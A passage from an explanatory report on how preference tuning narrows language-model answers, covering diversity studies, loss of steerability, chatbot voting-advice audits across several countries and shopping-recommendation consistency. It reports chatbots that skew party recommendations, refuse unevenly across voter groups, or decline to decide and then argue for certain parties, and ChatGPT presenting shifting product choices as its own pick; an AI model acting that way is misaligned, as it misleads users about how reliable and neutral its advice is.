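$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

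$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels. Without the bias, the exponent on the reference probability is 1 and the odds don't change, as GX-Chen and colleagues found for equal rewards. With any positive α, the exponent is greater than 1 and the more familiar answer becomes more likely. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and a 60/40 split in the reference model becomes 69/31. With the same α and a β of 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the split becomes about 99/1.

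To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more familiar reply was rated more helpful. They measured familiarity with two base models, which gave estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A reply whose familiarity relative to its rival was one standard deviation above the mean was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair than a reply one standard deviation below the mean.

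These estimates use a reply's average log-probability per token, so they can't go straight into the exponent, which applies to whole replies, but they do show how large the reward gaps are. If a familiar reply's tokens are on average about 10% more likely than another reply's, an α of 0.57 gives a reward gap of about 0.057. Raters would then choose the familiar reply 51.4% of the time, a preference that would be hard to notice in any single comparison. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the familiar reply's odds by 1.8, and at β = 0.01 by about 300.

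However, a clear, well-organised reply may be more helpful than a muddled one that is just as correct, and it may also be easier for a base model to predict. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing.

A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* has a similar weakness because it didn't control for correctness. Across four sets of preference data, five base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the four sets, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't obviously remove the pattern.

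If the bias extends from familiar phrasing to familiar names, it favours whoever is already well known. A rater who can't tell which of two accounting programs is better might choose the reply that names the one they have heard of. Training would then strengthen the established supplier's existing lead in the reference model. HelpSteer doesn't test this directly, since it measures how predictable a whole reply is, not how famous its recommendations are.

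### When narrowing is useful

Matching the raters' votes exactly would often make a model worse, because many votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues used preference data in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they cite research that attributes much of that disagreement to random noise.

If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, each rater would pick the better reply about 75% of the time. A model that reproduced their votes would then give the worse reply about a quarter of the time. Tuning at β = 0.1 from even odds would cut that to less than once in 70,000 replies. The exponent works like a majority vote, in which errors cancel out.

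On easy and medium problems in Slocum and colleagues' mathematics tests, standard DPO did better than versions that produced more varied solutions. Variety helped only on hard problems where the model could make many attempts, because a varied model was less likely to repeat the same failed approach. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question once and can't easily check the reply is usually better off with the most reliable answer.

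A simple count of different answers may also overstate how much useful variety narrowing removes. A base model produces plenty of useless variety, such as broken sentences and replies that ignore the question. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that preference-tuned models retain more variety than others when researchers count only high-quality answers. It also cites a finding that current methods can't selectively preserve variety where it is useful.

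The main fault is that preference tuning doesn't distinguish factual errors from legitimate disagreement. A good model should ignore the 20% of raters who choose the wrong boiling point for a chemical, but 20% who prefer a different housing policy may have a legitimate view that the model should sometimes present. The reward model receives both cases as an 80/20 split, and training applies the same β to each. To treat them differently, a developer would first have to decide which questions have more than one acceptable answer, and parties and suppliers that could lose share would have good reason to contest that decision.

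## How much narrower are tuned models in practice?

Tuned models usually give less varied answers than the base models they come from, but how much less depends on what researchers measure. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, two tuned versions of one model kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning, while their wording was mostly at least as varied as the base model's.

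A model's answers can vary in wording, ideas or viewpoint. Suppose someone asks a model ten times how a city should deal with traffic. If every answer recommends a congestion charge in different words, only the wording varies. If some answers suggest bus lanes or more expensive parking instead, the ideas vary too, but every answer still favours fewer cars. Someone who wants more roads will find their view represented only if the viewpoint varies too.

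### Which training stage removes the variety?

The study followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. It compared 13 of these copies on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested topics. Each copy answered every prompt 16 times. A separate program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The main measure of variety was the average distance between embeddings, which comes closest to measuring variety of ideas.

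One version, Think, was first trained to imitate 2.3 million worked answers written by two other models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. Another, Instruct, started from the fine-tuned Think model, was trained to imitate 2.2 million answers from a wider range of sources, and then also went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

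| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

According to the formulas above, preference tuning should narrow a model. Think lost only 4 points in that stage, probably because imitating other models had already left it with little variety to lose. The two models it imitated were themselves heavily tuned, so it may have picked up some of their narrowness. Instruct had more variety left before DPO and lost 23 points during it.

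The researchers conclude that the training data largely determines where the loss occurs. Instruct is not a clean test of this, because it started from Think's already narrowed model. Its net change of −38 is a loss of 62 points followed by a recovery of 24. The broader examples may have caused the recovery, but retraining on any new data might have done the same. Both versions ended with about a third of the original variety, so the broader data changed the timing of the loss more than its size.

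Part of the variety behind RL-Zero's 93% consists of mistakes, since these models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with correct answers only. On prompts with strict formatting rules, 83% of the loss of variety remained. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on two programming tests, 38% and less than 10%. Tuning therefore removed mostly good alternatives on the formatting and mathematics tasks, and mostly errors on the programming tests.

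Tuning also narrows story writing, where there is no single correct answer. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about seven completely different ones, while 16 from either tuned version were as varied as 2.6. But a language model used as a judge chose the tuned versions' stories more than 97% of the time. Tuning therefore helps someone who wants one good story, but it may not help a magazine that needs 16 different ones.

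The loss was especially large on contested topics, where the variety of Think's answers fell by 78%. But the study can't show which viewpoints disappeared, or whether any did. Think's answers to the same prompt still often contradicted each other, which could mean that it expressed several views or that it was incoherent. The researchers point out that a model can vary its answers widely and still leave out a whole side of an argument.

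### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that consulting several models adds little variety, because different models tend to give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They then compared embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

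Some answers matched word for word. Asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from all 25 models appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

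Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the paper's main claims, partly with answers that its authors had shared. They had a language model read each metaphor and label what it compared time to. In 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% a weaver. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver, with sculptors and pickpockets both more common than weavers. (Some answers offered several metaphors.)

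So the answers form one dominant group and many small ones, rather than two clusters, though this correction hardly makes the models look more original. The choice of topic matters more. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so they are a poor guide to how models answer in general.

Schaeffer and colleagues' second objection is that Jiang and colleagues made a similarity of 0.8 look high by comparing it with pairs of answers to different requests, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they will be more alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8.

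In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. By a rough calculation, at least 43% of the pairs would have to share an idea to reach 61%, even if every pair that shared one scored above 0.8. This assumes that the two sets of answers are otherwise comparable.

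The evidence that models resemble each other is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if every model had a distinct style, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to what distinct styles would produce, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 writers who think independently.

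### Can users get the variety back?

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that the problem has to be fixed through training. They quote the paper as calling for solutions "at the model training level", but another version of the paper presents training as one part of a broader approach. This matters because anyone can reword a prompt, but only developers can retrain a model.

The evidence for that claim was the failure of min-p, a sampling method that discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies.

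Sampling methods in general probably do little to widen a model's answers. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that tokens leading to sensible answers were mixed in the probability ranking with tokens leading to nonsense, so a higher temperature or a looser cut-off lets in both. In one test, they used a judge model to identify the sensible tokens and allowed only those for the first two steps. Variety in meaning rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 for no cut-off. The model already had other good answers available, but the usual settings couldn't separate them from the bad ones. Newer models still have the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city.

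Rewording the prompt does more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good.

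We don't yet know whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does it constantly may be copying a human habit faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Are models less varied than people?

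Surveys provide the human comparison that the metaphors lack. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match. If q is the model's distribution over the options and p is the human one, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are less varied than people's. If people split 55/45 on a question, two people chosen at random will agree 50.5% of the time. If a model splits 88/12, as the formula for preference tuning predicts at β = 0.1, two of its answers will match 79% of the time, so R is about 1.56.

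The researchers tested four small tuned models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families on two American surveys and one international survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers. For three of the models, the median ratio of human to model effective choices was between 1.61 and 2.92, so the models had roughly one-third to two-thirds as many effective choices as real members of the group. The fourth model's answers were about as varied as people's.

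On programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human-written ones. Both Gemma models were too narrow and both Qwen models were too varied, with median ratios ranging from 0.74 to 1.64. Tuning therefore doesn't always leave a model narrower than people, although this comparison may exaggerate the models' variety. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code. Some of the extra variety may therefore be mistakes, as with Olmo 3.

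Further training on human answers brought the models closer to human variety, whether they had started out too narrow or too varied. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's median ratio came within 10% of 1. Training on fewer answers could make the match worse, and the model that began closest to human variety reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. So imitation doesn't in itself make a model narrower. Olmo 3's Think version became narrower by imitating two models, but the survey answers used here came from thousands of people.

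Like entropy, the survey test measures the spread of viewpoints but not which one is most common, so a model can reverse the public's majority and still have a perfect ratio of 1. For a political party, that reversal could matter more than the ratio.

### Can a tuned model still take the other side?

The measurements so far mostly cover what a model answers when nobody asks for a particular view. These defaults matter most for users who say nothing about themselves. Users who state a view depend on steerability, or how well a model takes up a perspective when told to. A model that suggests meat dishes by default can still be useful to a vegan if it adjusts once she mentions her diet.

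In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model to favour one view also makes it worse at expressing the opposite one. They used about 3,000 questions on everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, which reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and the answer reflects how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. The researchers trained separate copies of each model towards each end of each dimension, then tested the copies on questions that weren't in their training data.

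The table shows results for Meta's Llama-3.1, averaged over 12 copies. The last column shows results after a later repair, which trained the copies only to recognise which answer matches a described view.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
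| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first figure is 50% by design, because the average includes copies trained in opposite directions. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the right answer for both sides, so after training the copies nearly always chose the trained side even when the prompt told them to choose the other. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The effect also spread to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. The models had apparently learned a general preference, not just answers to particular questions.

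The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the answer fully took the requested side and 4 was neutral. When the prompt asked for the side opposed by training, the average score fell from 6.3 to 5.1. The models could still argue for a view they almost never picked from a list. But their default answers shifted strongly toward the trained side, from a neutral 4.0 to 6.1.

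Dierking and colleagues found that the models stopped following instructions mostly because they no longer knew which answer was the other side's, rather than because they recognised it and refused to give it. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching answer. Training on recognition alone restored steerability and left the default largely in place.

This doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. The prompts for the two tests were worded similarly, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other. The paper's smaller test on American opinion surveys fits the explanation less well. After training towards the majority views of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, steerability on political questions fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Even so, recognition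 training raised steerability to 66%.

The experiments also test how disagreement among raters affects the result. Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of this report's β, so the values below are converted, and a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty. With unanimous preferences, RLHF led the model to choose the trained side 52% of the time at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.05 and 90% at β = 0.02. At β = 0.001, it did so 92% of the time with unanimous preferences and 93% when a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side. The 25% minority made essentially no difference, which is the kind of amplification the theory predicts.

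With a 55/45 split, the figure was 70%, far below the near-certainty that the formula gives at such a small β. The shortfall seems to come from errors in the reward models. Each training question had only one preference label, so a reward model had to infer the majority view across questions, and with labels this evenly mixed it often scored the minority's answer higher. The narrow majority still gained an advantage despite these errors.

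A model can have a strong default without losing much steerability. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, it chose the trained side almost every time at every β they tried, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. The role of β is less clear for free text, where the RLHF models trained with the weakest penalty were more steerable than those trained at β = 0.1.

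Commercial models learn from many kinds of data at once, so they have probably lost less steerability than models trained on a single value. But testing only their default answers would not reveal whatever they have lost. A minority view or a small supplier loses the people who have no preference when the default is narrow, and also loses some of the people who ask for it when the model is hard to steer.

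## Which parties and political views come up most often?

Audits in several countries have found that when people ask chatbots how to vote, the chatbots tend to recommend a few parties far more often than the users' views would justify. The favoured parties include the far right and the green left in the Netherlands, the Communists in Japan and, in ChatGPT's answers, a small opposition party in Hungary. A general lean to the left or right could not produce all of these results.

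Counting how often a chatbot recommends each party reveals a skew only if there is a baseline, the share each party should have received. Most auditors create one by presenting a party's published positions to the chatbot as the views of an invented voter, then checking whether it recommends that party.

### Two parties in the Netherlands

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. According to its report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), staff used statements from two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build profiles that each matched one party, then asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile. Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 per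 party, while *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (Al Jazeera, 2025) gives 1,500 in total.

In over 56% of cases, the first choice was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release, *AP warns*, 2025). The PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25% (DutchNews.nl, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). At the time, 15 parties held seats in parliament (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025). If each party had the same number of profiles, an accurate chatbot would have put these two first in about 13% of cases.

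The chatbots almost never named four parties first, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions exactly. These were the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the Calvinist SGP and DENK, which draws much of its support from voters with a migrant background. Parties in the political centre also rarely appeared. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which one party on each side pulls in the voters around it.

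Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick whichever party on the user's side "seems like a safe choice", and may fail to tell similar parties apart. The two parties that the chatbots recommended most often were the ones pollsters expected to win the most seats, which fits this account. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

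The narrowing described earlier could produce the same effect. If a model assigns the PVV a slightly higher probability than neighbouring parties for most right-wing profiles, sharpening the distribution will give the PVV nearly all the recommendations. The Dutch test can't show whether this happened, because the authority saw only the chatbots' answers.

### Other countries, other winners

The Hungarian results are harder to explain by popularity. Before the 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). Researchers used data from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting aid, to build five profiles that copied party positions. They gave each profile to each chatbot ten times with the question "Who should I vote for?" and ten times with a request for the percentage match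 with each party, for a total of 200 answers.

When given the views of Fidesz, then the governing party, Gemini identified Fidesz in all ten of its voting recommendations and ChatGPT did so in five. When given the views of Tisza, the main opposition party, Gemini identified Tisza once and ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition as the closest match in half of its answers, although polls gave that party no significant chance of entering parliament. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* points out that Tisza later defeated Fidesz and won a two-thirds majority, and that Liberties doesn't claim the chatbots affected the result.

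Ten answers give only a rough estimate. Even if ChatGPT picked Tisza 25% of the time, there would be about a 6% chance that none of its ten answers did. But chance can't plausibly explain Gemini's results of ten out of ten for one party and one out of ten for the other.

Outdated information may explain much of the gap. Tisza became a major party only in 2024, and every answer ChatGPT gave to the Tisza profile discussed parties that weren't standing. In a written answer to parliament, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the Dutch government cites a news report about a voting aid that recommended parties not on the ballot, and says that voting aids built on language models stay unreliable even under very strict instructions. Models may have even less information about local parties. In March 2026, NL Times reported a warning from the Dutch regulator that chatbots left these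 parties out ahead of municipal elections.

Outdated information does more harm close to an election. Many people use voting aids only days before the vote, and the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) predicts that they will use chatbots the same way. By then, the list of parties may have changed since the model was trained.

In tests on Danish politics in February and March 2026, language models recommended three parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release, describes the tests, which covered models from several families, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers created fictional voters from real candidates' questionnaire answers and asked the models to recommend a party to each. Some models never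 ranked three right or centre-right parties first: Venstre, the Conservatives and the Denmark Democrats. The researchers supplied no background information and relied on what the models had learned in training, so a skew can arise without retrieved web pages.

In the German study *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked which party each should choose. He compared its answers with those of a proximity model, a formula that picks the party closest to the respondent's views and gives more weight to the issues the respondent cares about. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or the BSW, which split from it.

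Even so, Atkinson found that most respondents would choose a party closer to their views if they followed Gemini's advice. The benefit was larger for people with little interest in politics or little formal education. A skewed adviser can therefore help most of its users while still taking votes from particular parties. For example, a voter who moves from a distant party to the second-closest one is better off, but the closest party still misses out on a vote it should have won.

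Which party comes out ahead also depends on whether researchers count mentions or recommendations. In Spain, a team at the Open University of Catalonia sent chatbots more than 1,200 questions, such as whom to vote for if worried about unemployment. According to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, the chatbots named the conservative Partido Popular most often, but explicitly recommended it in fewer than 30% of cases. The centre-left PSOE led the recommendations on every platform. These questions have no correct answer, so the results show the chatbots' default answers, which are not necessarily errors.

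### Why the Communists in Japan?

For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) ran a much larger audit during the last week of Japan's 2026 general election campaign. They sent 36,300 prompts to five models: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched the social network X as well as the web. Each prompt described a man or woman in an urban or rural part of one of 11 regions, told the model to search for current information, and asked it to choose one of 11 parties.

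In 24 of the 25 versions of the prompt, the voter also named one issue as the most important and gave a left-leaning or right-leaning view on it. The remaining version included no view and served as the control. The table shows how many percentage points some of the left-leaning views added to the Communist Party's share of recommendations, compared with the control. The Grok column is for the version of Grok without X.

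| Voter's view | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 |
| Move away from nuclear power | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 |
| End the sales tax on food | +5 | −7 | +6 | −2 |
| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 |

On every issue where the Communists held a left-leaning position, at least one other party held the same one, usually the Social Democrats and often Reiwa Shinsengumi, another left-wing party. So several parties were equally good matches for a voter who wanted to keep the constitution, but Grok recommended the Communists about 99% of the time. This is mode collapse in the sense used earlier.

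Some recommendations were poor matches. Wanting closer cooperation with China raised the Communists' share by 60 points with GPT-5 Mini, although the party had answered "neither" when a newspaper asked whether it favoured stronger ties. Wanting more foreign workers raised the share of the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by 72 points with the same model, although the LDP had also answered "neither" on that question, while the Communists and the Social Democrats both leaned towards accepting more.

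The models did not uniformly lean left on the control prompts. Both versions of Grok and GPT-4o Mini recommended the LDP in 41% to 50% of cases, and four of the five models named the Communists in less than 2%. The fifth, GPT-5 Mini, named the Communists in 7% of cases and the LDP in 5%, and refused to choose in more than half.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the Communists' advantage to the information available to the models. The party's website, which includes the daily newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*, is fully open, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect pages for AI systems. Party websites were the main source for 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers. The Communist site was the model's second most cited, after a television broadcaster's.

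Miyazaki and Hall also asked four models to label 30 web addresses as news media or public relations, 100 times with web search and 100 times without. The models nearly always labelled newspapers and broadcasters as news, but some often gave certain party pages the same label. *Akahata* is hard to classify, as Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge, because it has a masthead, editorials and ordinary news articles. A model that calls it a newspaper isn't clearly wrong, but it may treat a party's advocacy for itself as independent reporting.

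Grok's results weaken this explanation. Newspapers were the main source for 48% of its answers without X and 41% with it, yet both versions had some of the strongest leanings towards the Communists. The newspapers' blocking was also evidently incomplete, since Grok could cite them so often.

Miyazaki and Hall ran a more direct test in March 2026, after the election, by switching off web search for four of their models. The link between left-leaning views and the Communists weakened substantially for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok. It barely changed in newer and larger models. For GPT-5.4, a left-leaning view raised the Communists' share by an average of 56 points across all the issues with web search and 60 without. For Claude Opus 4.6, the increases were 43 and 42 points.

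Retrieved pages therefore seem to matter about as much as training for some models and very little for others. The open website could still have influenced the second group through training, because a page that search programs can read is also easy to collect as training data, but nobody has tested this.

The order of the parties in the prompt may also have contributed. Every prompt listed the Communists fifth, Reiwa sixth and the Social Democrats ninth, so a model that favoured earlier options would choose the Communists over two parties with similar positions. Gu and colleagues found strong order effects in random choices. Shuffling the list would show whether order also matters here.

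If retrieval does matter, newspapers that block AI companies protect their copyright but leave the parties as the source of more of the available information. Chatbot developers can respond by using a comparable source for each party. The developers of Wahl.Chat, a German election chatbot that Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe, made it rely on party manifestos and tell users when a manifesto doesn't address their question.

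### Refusals change the shares

A chatbot can also decline to recommend anyone, and this can help one side even if all the recommendations it does give are correct. A party's recommendation share is

$$s = (1-r)\,a$$

where r is the refusal rate and a is the party's share of the answers that name a party. An audit that leaves out refusals measures only a.

*LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users*, an American audit, gave 12 models six descriptions of a voter, each followed by the question of whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. Each model answered every question ten times with the parties in each order, which produced 1,440 answers. The models could reply only with a party's name or "I cannot assist you". The table shows how often they recommended the party the voter leaned towards.

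| Voter's description | Democratic version | Republican version |
|---|---|---|
| Socially and economically liberal, or conservative | 94% | 89% |
| Typically, but not always, agrees with the party | 44% | 36% |
| Agrees with the party but dislikes its methods | 13% | 16% |

The models gave 700 recommendations, none of them for the opposing party, and refused in the remaining 51% of answers. But even if the models made no mistakes, a million liberals and a million conservatives asking for advice would not get equal numbers of recommendations. About 942,000 liberals and 888,000 conservatives would get one, so the Democrats would gain 54,000 more recommendations than the Republicans.

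The gap was most extreme for Gemini 3 Flash, which refused 92% of the time and recommended the Democrats in all ten of its other answers. It would get a perfect score on a test of accuracy alone. However, these ten recommendations are weak evidence of a preference, because each prompt ran ten times at a temperature of zero, where repeated answers are nearly identical. A single prompt could have produced all ten. Other models leaned towards the Republicans. Qwen 3 14B recommended them in 39% of its answers and the Democrats in 32%, although equal numbers of voters leaned towards each party.

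The models' perfect accuracy is consistent with the Dutch results. On these American prompts, a model only has to tell left from right, which the Dutch chatbots could mostly do. The chatbots had trouble choosing among several parties on the same side, a choice the American prompts didn't include.

In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party to 21% of voters with right-leaning views and 16% of those with left-leaning views. The rate was 38% for voters who wanted fewer foreign workers, so parties that campaign for less immigration lost the chance to be recommended to many of their most likely supporters.

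Refusals can also hide differences in the answers that models do give. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the LDP's low share of GPT-5 Mini's control answers, 4.6%, to the model's 55% refusal rate. But refusals explain only part of the gap between that share and the 50% the LDP received from the Grok version without X, which never refused. Among the GPT-5 Mini answers that named a party, the LDP still received only about 10%.

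A chatbot that at first refuses to give voting advice may still go on to give it. Before the 2026 election in Wales, BBC journalists posed as three fictional voters and questioned six chatbots. Some refused at first, but *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* reports that all six eventually recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters. In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini sometimes said they couldn't decide for the user and then gave a detailed analysis that favoured certain parties. Audits that send a single message and look for an explicit refusal can therefore overstate how often users leave without advice.

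A model's refusal rate also depends on the prompt, as does the rest of its output distribution. Gemini 3 Flash refused nearly all the American requests, but it gave Atkinson enough recommendations to compare with his formula across thousands of Germans.

### A model's opinions and its advice

Many studies of political bias give a model a questionnaire and treat the answers as the model's own views. This tests something different from voting advice, where the model has to find a party that shares the user's views.

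The Danish researchers ran both tests. On the questionnaire, all the models came out in the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. But the parties that gained from the models' recommendations included Liberal Alliance, on the right. The Social Democrats and The Alternative should have gained the most if the models had simply recommended the parties closest to their own answers.

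The American results suggest that a model can lean left on a questionnaire and still recommend the party that fits a conservative voter. Where there are five conservative parties, a model with no lean can recommend the same one to every conservative. In Japan, the parties that models named when voters gave no view did not reliably predict what they recommended when voters gave one. Grok without X named the Communists for 1.6% of voters who gave no view, but for about 99% of those who wanted to ban corporate donations.

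Few real people agree with one party on everything, as the invented Dutch and Hungarian voters did, and few choose a party on a single issue, as the invented Japanese voters did. Someone who is left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration is harder to match with a party, and a chatbot's errors may be larger or favor different parties. Atkinson avoids this problem by using survey answers, but his respondents didn't write the prompts. Real users may be vague, ask follow-up questions, or mention a party they could never support.

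Voters may also care about more than how closely a party matches their views. Liberties found that the chatbots gave almost no attention to tactical voting, local candidates or whether a party could get into parliament. A Hungarian who mainly wanted a change of government might have had good reason to choose Tisza over a party that matched their views slightly better. An audit that counts only the closest match as correct would treat recommending Tisza to that voter as a mistake.

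The overall shares also depend on who asks. The Dutch authority's test included every party's positions, but chatbot users aren't spread evenly across the parties. If most of them are young and left-leaning, GroenLinks-PvdA could receive well over 25% of real recommendations and the PVV well under 30%. The errors for individual voters don't depend on this mix. For example, a voter who agrees with the CDA on every question but never sees its name has received bad advice.

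## Which products and suppliers come up most often?

Chatbots almost never give the same list of products twice, but a few brands appear in most of the lists. A brand's share of recommendations can therefore stay steady even when individual answers vary.

### How much do the lists change?

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) used 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots. In September 2026, the Maastricht-led team asked each question three times on the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and three times through each company's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. They also typed the questions into Google Search, which shows an AI-written summary called an AI Overview above some results.

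The table covers the three versions that shoppers see. It gives the mean Jaccard overlap between the products in two answers to the same question, and how many products two lists of five would share at that overlap. The last two columns cover only answers that recommended at least one product or brand.

| Service | Overlap between repeats | Shared products in two lists of five | States a personal preference | Calls a product the best |
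|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | about 1.5 | 79% | 73% |
| Gemini | 0.287 | about 2.2 | 7% | 43% |
| AI Overviews | 0.421 | about 3 | 2% | 48% |

ChatGPT changed its recommendations the most but was also the most likely to present one as its own pick. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed from each other about as much as a ChatGPT answer differed from an AI Overview. A shopper who reads "my pick" can't tell from the answer that someone else who asks the same question may get a different one.

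The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. The AI Overview figures come from only 134 of 351 searches, because the researchers often could not recover a summary from Google.

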